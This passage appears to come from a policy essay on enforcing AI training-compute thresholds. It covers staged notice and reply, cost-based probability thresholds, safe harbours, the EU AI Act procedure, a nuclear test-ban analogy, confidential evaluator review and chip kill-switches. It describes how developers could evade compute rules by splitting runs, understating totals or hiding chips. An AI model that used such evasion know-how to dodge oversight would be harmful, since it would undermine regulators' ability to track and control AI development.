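These differences are smaller at low thresholds, which would also cover university groups and volunteer projects. Some of these groups would have no lawyer and few written records. They might split their jobs because a computing centre told them to, much as Sowers's wife followed a teller's advice.

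## From a warning to a finding: notice, reply and proportionate response

Unlike the agents in most of the American banking cases, a regulator of AI training could ask for an explanation before acting. A fair procedure might have seven steps:

1. Declaration. Before training starts, the developer tells the regulator the planned total compute, the sites and accounts involved, and any older models it will build on.
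2. Flag. Software compares cloud providers' records with the declarations and marks whatever doesn't fit. A flag has no legal effect, and a person looks at it before anyone contacts the developer.
3. Request for explanation. The regulator shows the developer the records behind the flag and asks something specific, such as why 40 jobs ended after the same number of hours.
4. Confidential review. If the answer leaves a gap, a reviewer bound to secrecy reads the scheduler settings, fault logs and plans.
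5. Inspection. Inspectors visit the site, compare the weights from different jobs, or take their own measurements.
6. Finding. The regulator sends the developer a draft decision, considers the reply, and then decides and gives reasons.
7. Sanction. The penalty can range from correcting a declaration to a fine or, in the worst cases, an order to stop training.

Most cases should end with the request for an explanation. If a university group's jobs all stopped after 24 hours, the group can send the regulator a link to its computing centre's rules. If someone might delete logs, the regulator can order the developer to preserve them.

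In the finding, the regulator has to decide separately whether the model's total compute crossed the threshold and whether anyone hid it. The first question is a matter of counting, so the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" is enough. Alleging concealment means accusing someone of dishonesty, so it should require the stricter standard that American courts call "clear and convincing evidence". A prison sentence would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, as for other crimes. A developer who miscounted would have to correct the figure and carry out the overdue tests, but would not have a finding of evasion on its record.

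### How sure a regulator needs to be

The earlier steps need much less proof. Let p be the probability that the developer has broken the rule, F the cost of acting against an innocent developer (a false alarm), and M the harm that acting would prevent if the developer is guilty (the cost of a miss). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

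p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a hidden run would do $400 million of harm if it were never discovered, and answering a written question costs an innocent developer about $10,000 in staff time. If every violator's answer revealed the violation, the regulator should send the question whenever the chance of a violation is above 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. If only one violator in ten revealed it, questioning a violator would prevent $40 million of harm on average, and the required chance would rise to one in 4,000. On these figures, a regulator could question every developer of a large model without waiting for a flag.

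By contrast, cancelling a training run worth $100 million requires, by the same formula, a probability of 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%, that the flag is correct. A flag has roughly that chance of being correct in the earlier example of a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate, so a single flag would almost justify destroying the developer's work.

That result is misleading because it compares cancelling the run with doing nothing. The regulator could also leave the chips running and inspect the site over the next two weeks. If the inspection would still prevent nine-tenths of the harm, cancelling the run now would prevent only $40 million more, so the required probability rises to 71%.

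The regulator could also pause the run during the inspection. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 10,000 chips for two weeks costs $6.7 million, and the table includes another $2.5 million for the delay to the product. All the figures for harm are invented.

| Action | Cost if the developer is innocent | Harm prevented if guilty | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | $10,000 | $400 million | 0.0025% |
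| Cancelling the run, compared with doing nothing | $100 million | $400 million | 20% |
| Cancelling the run, compared with inspecting first | $100 million | $40 million | 71% |
| Two-week pause, where the training itself is banned | $9.2 million | $40 million | 19% |
| Two-week pause, where the law only requires documents and tests | $9.2 million | $0.5 million | 95% |

The last two rows show the same two-week pause under different laws. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues proposed, a banned run might do serious harm during the pause. In California, the public would receive a transparency report two weeks late.

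A regulator should also take the easiest step that could change the probability before using the formula to decide on a more burdensome one. For the two-site company in California, the 54% chance of hiding would be enough for a pause under a ban, but one phone call about the suspicious form might reduce that chance to 2%.

The probability the rule requires depends on M, and estimates of M for advanced AI can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The rule also treats a dollar taken from an innocent company as equal to a dollar of harm prevented, which courts do not do when they punish people. It suits questions, inspections and temporary measures better than findings and penalties, which should have fixed standards of proof.

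### Safe harbours for the four practices

Safe harbours could spare honest developers most of these questions. A developer who met the stated conditions would know that the regulator would not treat the splitting itself as a sign of evasion. All the compute would still count toward the model's total, so a developer could not use a safe harbour to stay below a threshold.

| Practice | Conditions | What the regulator could still question |
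|---|---|---|
| Restarts | Each job starts from weights that match a checkpoint of the same run, and the developer keeps the scheduler's record of why the previous job ended | Jobs missing from the run's total |
| Staged training | The developer enters each stage in a running total before it begins, including the compute behind any inherited weights | Stages left out or entered late |
| Multi-site training | The developer gives advance notice of the sites, the accounts and the person responsible, and keeps a count of the tokens processed at each site | Sites or accounts missing from the notice |
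| Reuse of older models | The developer names the teacher or source model and records how it got access and roughly how much output it used | False names, and access that broke other laws |

The conditions need to allow for normal engineering. Converted or averaged weights, like those at the start of K2-Horizon's mid-training, don't match any saved file. The developer should still be able to qualify by keeping the original files and showing how it converted or averaged them.

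Advance notice is difficult when sites join during a run, as happens in volunteer projects and on borrowed chips. The developer could give the expected range of sites at the start and send an updated list every week. For a project like Covenant-72B, whose participants appear only as ID numbers, the condition could be a complete record of contributions instead of a list of names.

If the teacher is another company's closed model, the developer should only need to name it and state that its compute is unknown. The regulator can then ask the teacher's owner.

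Failing to meet a safe-harbour condition should lead only to a request for an explanation. Otherwise the safe harbours would harm honest groups that keep few records. For small projects far below any threshold, a one-page declaration would probably be enough.

### Whether safe harbours help evaders

One objection to safe harbours is that evaders can learn from them what an innocent workload should look like. A developer could split a run into jobs that resemble restarts, file the right forms and expect the regulator not to investigate. The usual reply is that a false declaration would itself be an offence, and one easier to prove than the purpose of a split, though how well this works depends on what the evader does.

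A developer who splits the run but declares everything truthfully gains nothing, because the threshold still applies to the total.

If the developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP while its own accounts show 2 × 10^25, the regulator has to show that the declaration was false and that the person who signed it knew this or didn't care whether it was true. It no longer has to establish why the run had two parts. Intent still matters, because otherwise every careless mistake on a form would be an offence, but the question is much narrower. An investigator can compare two documents instead of reconstructing a series of engineering decisions.

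Small lies about compute are harder to prove. Under Europe's 30% margin of error, a developer could declare just under 10^25 FLOP for a model that used 1.3 × 10^25 and blame the estimation method. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true figure, so a company whose estimates are nearly always too low deserves a closer look. But with only two or three models per company, that pattern would take years to appear.

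An omitted teacher model is harder still to detect, so the safe harbour for reuse is the easiest of the four to abuse.

The reply does not work at all against a developer who declares nothing and trains on chips the regulator doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed of Meta's Llama 3 run, 10,000 chips would pass the European threshold in 29 days and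 California's in about 290.

A developer that hides its chips would have done so with or without safe harbours. Safe harbours let inspectors spend less time on declared runs and more time searching for undeclared ones.

Penalties also have to be large enough. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of being caught × fine > gain from evading

The maximum European fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If evasion would save the company €10 million, a 1.7% chance of being caught is enough to make evasion unprofitable. For a start-up facing the €15 million maximum, the chance would have to be 67% for the same saving. The threat of having its model withdrawn from the market may matter more to a start-up than the fine.

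### How developers contest a classification in Europe

The European AI Act already has a procedure for disputes about compute thresholds. When a developer notifies the European Commission that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, the developer may argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

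The burden of proof is on the developer, which can submit test results, forecasts of the model's performance, and details of its design and training data. The Commission then considers whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the risks still exist and the developer has to keep managing them.

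Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision. The developer has a right to reply and to see its file, except for other parties' confidential information. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

The safety duties continue during the dispute, so a developer gains nothing by prolonging it. If the developer wins, the duties end when it learns of the decision. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change substantially or the developer's information was misleading. If a developer never notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the developer.

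Placing the burden on the developer is reasonable because the presumption starts from a number the developer itself calculated, and the dispute is about abilities it can test better than anyone else. If the Commission is wrong, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork but can keep training.

It would be much less reasonable to presume evasion from a series of short jobs and require the developer to prove an innocent purpose. Meta found no cause for many of its hardware failures, so even a company with good records could not always explain why a job ended. A compute rule could require the developer to show how it calculated its compute total and the regulator to prove that someone hid part of it.

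The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, describes its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". It encourages developers to stay in informal contact while a model is in training. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The guidelines don't require it to use these powers in that order, so the staged approach depends partly on officials keeping to it.

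### Questions and inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty addresses a similar problem, since a large mining blast can shake the ground much as a small nuclear test would. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, coordinates the treaty's monitoring stations, which record tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. Under the treaty, a government that suspects a violation should "whenever possible" try to clear the matter up before asking for an inspection (CTBTO, 2023).

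The other government must answer a direct question within 48 hours. A government that prefers not to ask directly can go through the treaty's Executive Council, a committee of member states. The council has 24 hours to pass on the question and another 24 to pass back the reply, so the answer should arrive within four days. If the answer is inadequate, the asking government can request further clarification and then a meeting of the council, which may recommend measures against the other state.

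Any member may request an inspection without waiting for these exchanges to finish. The request must be based on monitoring data or other technical evidence, and governments must refrain from "unfounded or abusive" requests. The inspection's only purpose is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, to gather facts about who was responsible. Inspectors must be as unintrusive as the task allows, and the host country may protect sensitive sites and information unrelated to the treaty.

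Governments can also prevent some false alarms. The treaty's Protocol provides for voluntary notice, in advance if possible, of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more. The notice gives the place, time, amount of explosive and purpose. When the stations record a blast at a quarry, analysts can compare it with a notice they already have. Advance notice of a multi-site training run would work similarly, and developers would have more reason to give it if it came with a safe harbour.

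The comparison has some weaknesses. The treaty has not entered into force, so governments have never used its inspection procedure in a real dispute, although the stations operate. A 48-hour deadline would also be too short for a university group with no lawyer. Two weeks, the period the European Union allows for notifications, would be more realistic unless the training itself might be dangerous.

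The treaty also bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't need to establish a motive. A rule based on a model's total compute doesn't require proof of motive either, but an offence of compute structuring does.

### Protecting secrets during a review

Reviewers often need the information that developers want to keep private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as its examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish. Reviewers couldn't review a split workload without that information.

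As one solution, Anthropic announced in that post that it has given people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

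Anthropic used this power extensively in November on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers advance faster. METR still published its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the conclusions for themselves.

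The removals led to a dispute with the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined because publication could help its competitors. On 4 December, Byrne (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but argued that the company could show it to the committee in confidence and asked for a copy by 11 December.

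A compute review also needs separate versions for the public and the regulator. The developer could propose cuts to the public version, but the regulator should receive everything, and someone other than the developer should settle disagreements about the cuts. If a compute review followed Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a company suspected of hiding compute could remove the disputed total from the report as confidential training information.

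In the European Union, developers send their notifications through a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must also protect the trade secrets it learns during an investigation.

Confidential review also has critics. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' opaque judgement. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

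This criticism applies less to training compute, because a developer's total is a specific claim and two reviewers with the same records should arrive at similar figures. Deciding whether a manager meant to conceal a site is closer to the kind of judgement that worries Cotra. The regulator should publish as much of its reasoning about intent as it can, including the evidence in the developer's favour.

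Reviewers should also be independent of the developers they review. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate, and Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support and fund resident evaluators. For a compute review, public funding would be better than fees from the developer, because a reviewer who depended on those fees would have a reason to accept weak explanations.

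### When a chip gives the verdict

A hardware verdict of "over the limit" still needs review. On its own, it should lead only to a request for an explanation, because the cause could be as innocent as recomputed activations. A verdict of "within the limit" shouldn't end an inquiry if a whistleblower has reported another site, because the chip counts only the work it runs.

Some proposals would nevertheless have chips enforce the rules automatically. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill-switches, which can disable chips remotely, and three include offline licensing, which requires a chip to have a valid permit to keep working. Six include challenge inspections, so several combine inspections with automatic controls.

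The case for automatic enforcement is strongest when delay is dangerous. A developer close to finishing a banned model could use the days allowed for a reply to finish it and copy the weights abroad. A chip that stops itself leaves no time for that, and no official has to decide whether to confront a powerful company. The decision rule supports this argument if the harm is large enough. Cancelling a $100 million run would be worthwhile even if there were only a one in 10,000 chance that stopping it immediately would prevent $1 trillion of harm that no later inspection could prevent.

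But a regulator who accepted that estimate would have to cancel runs on almost any warning, including the many false ones. A single chip that stopped by mistake could halt a whole run. If each chip did this once in ten years, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every nine hours. A single verdict for the whole run would avoid most of these stops, if the chips could combine their counts reliably. A kill-switch would also be a target for hackers and hostile governments.

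Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether such measures are technically feasible, but leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They treat shutting down a whole facility as a last resort. They argue that governments would be more willing to join an agreement if the measures let permitted work continue.

A short automatic pause might be a reasonable compromise where the training itself is banned. The chips would save a checkpoint and stop, then resume after 48 hours unless a reviewer had found grounds for a longer pause. For 10,000 chips, this would cost an innocent developer about $960,000, but no training would be lost. If the pause prevented $40 million of harm in a guilty case, it would be justified when the probability of guilt was at least about 2.3%, compared with 71% for cancelling the run. The automatic restart matters as much as the pause, because it means the regulator,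 rather than the developer, has to act before the deadline.
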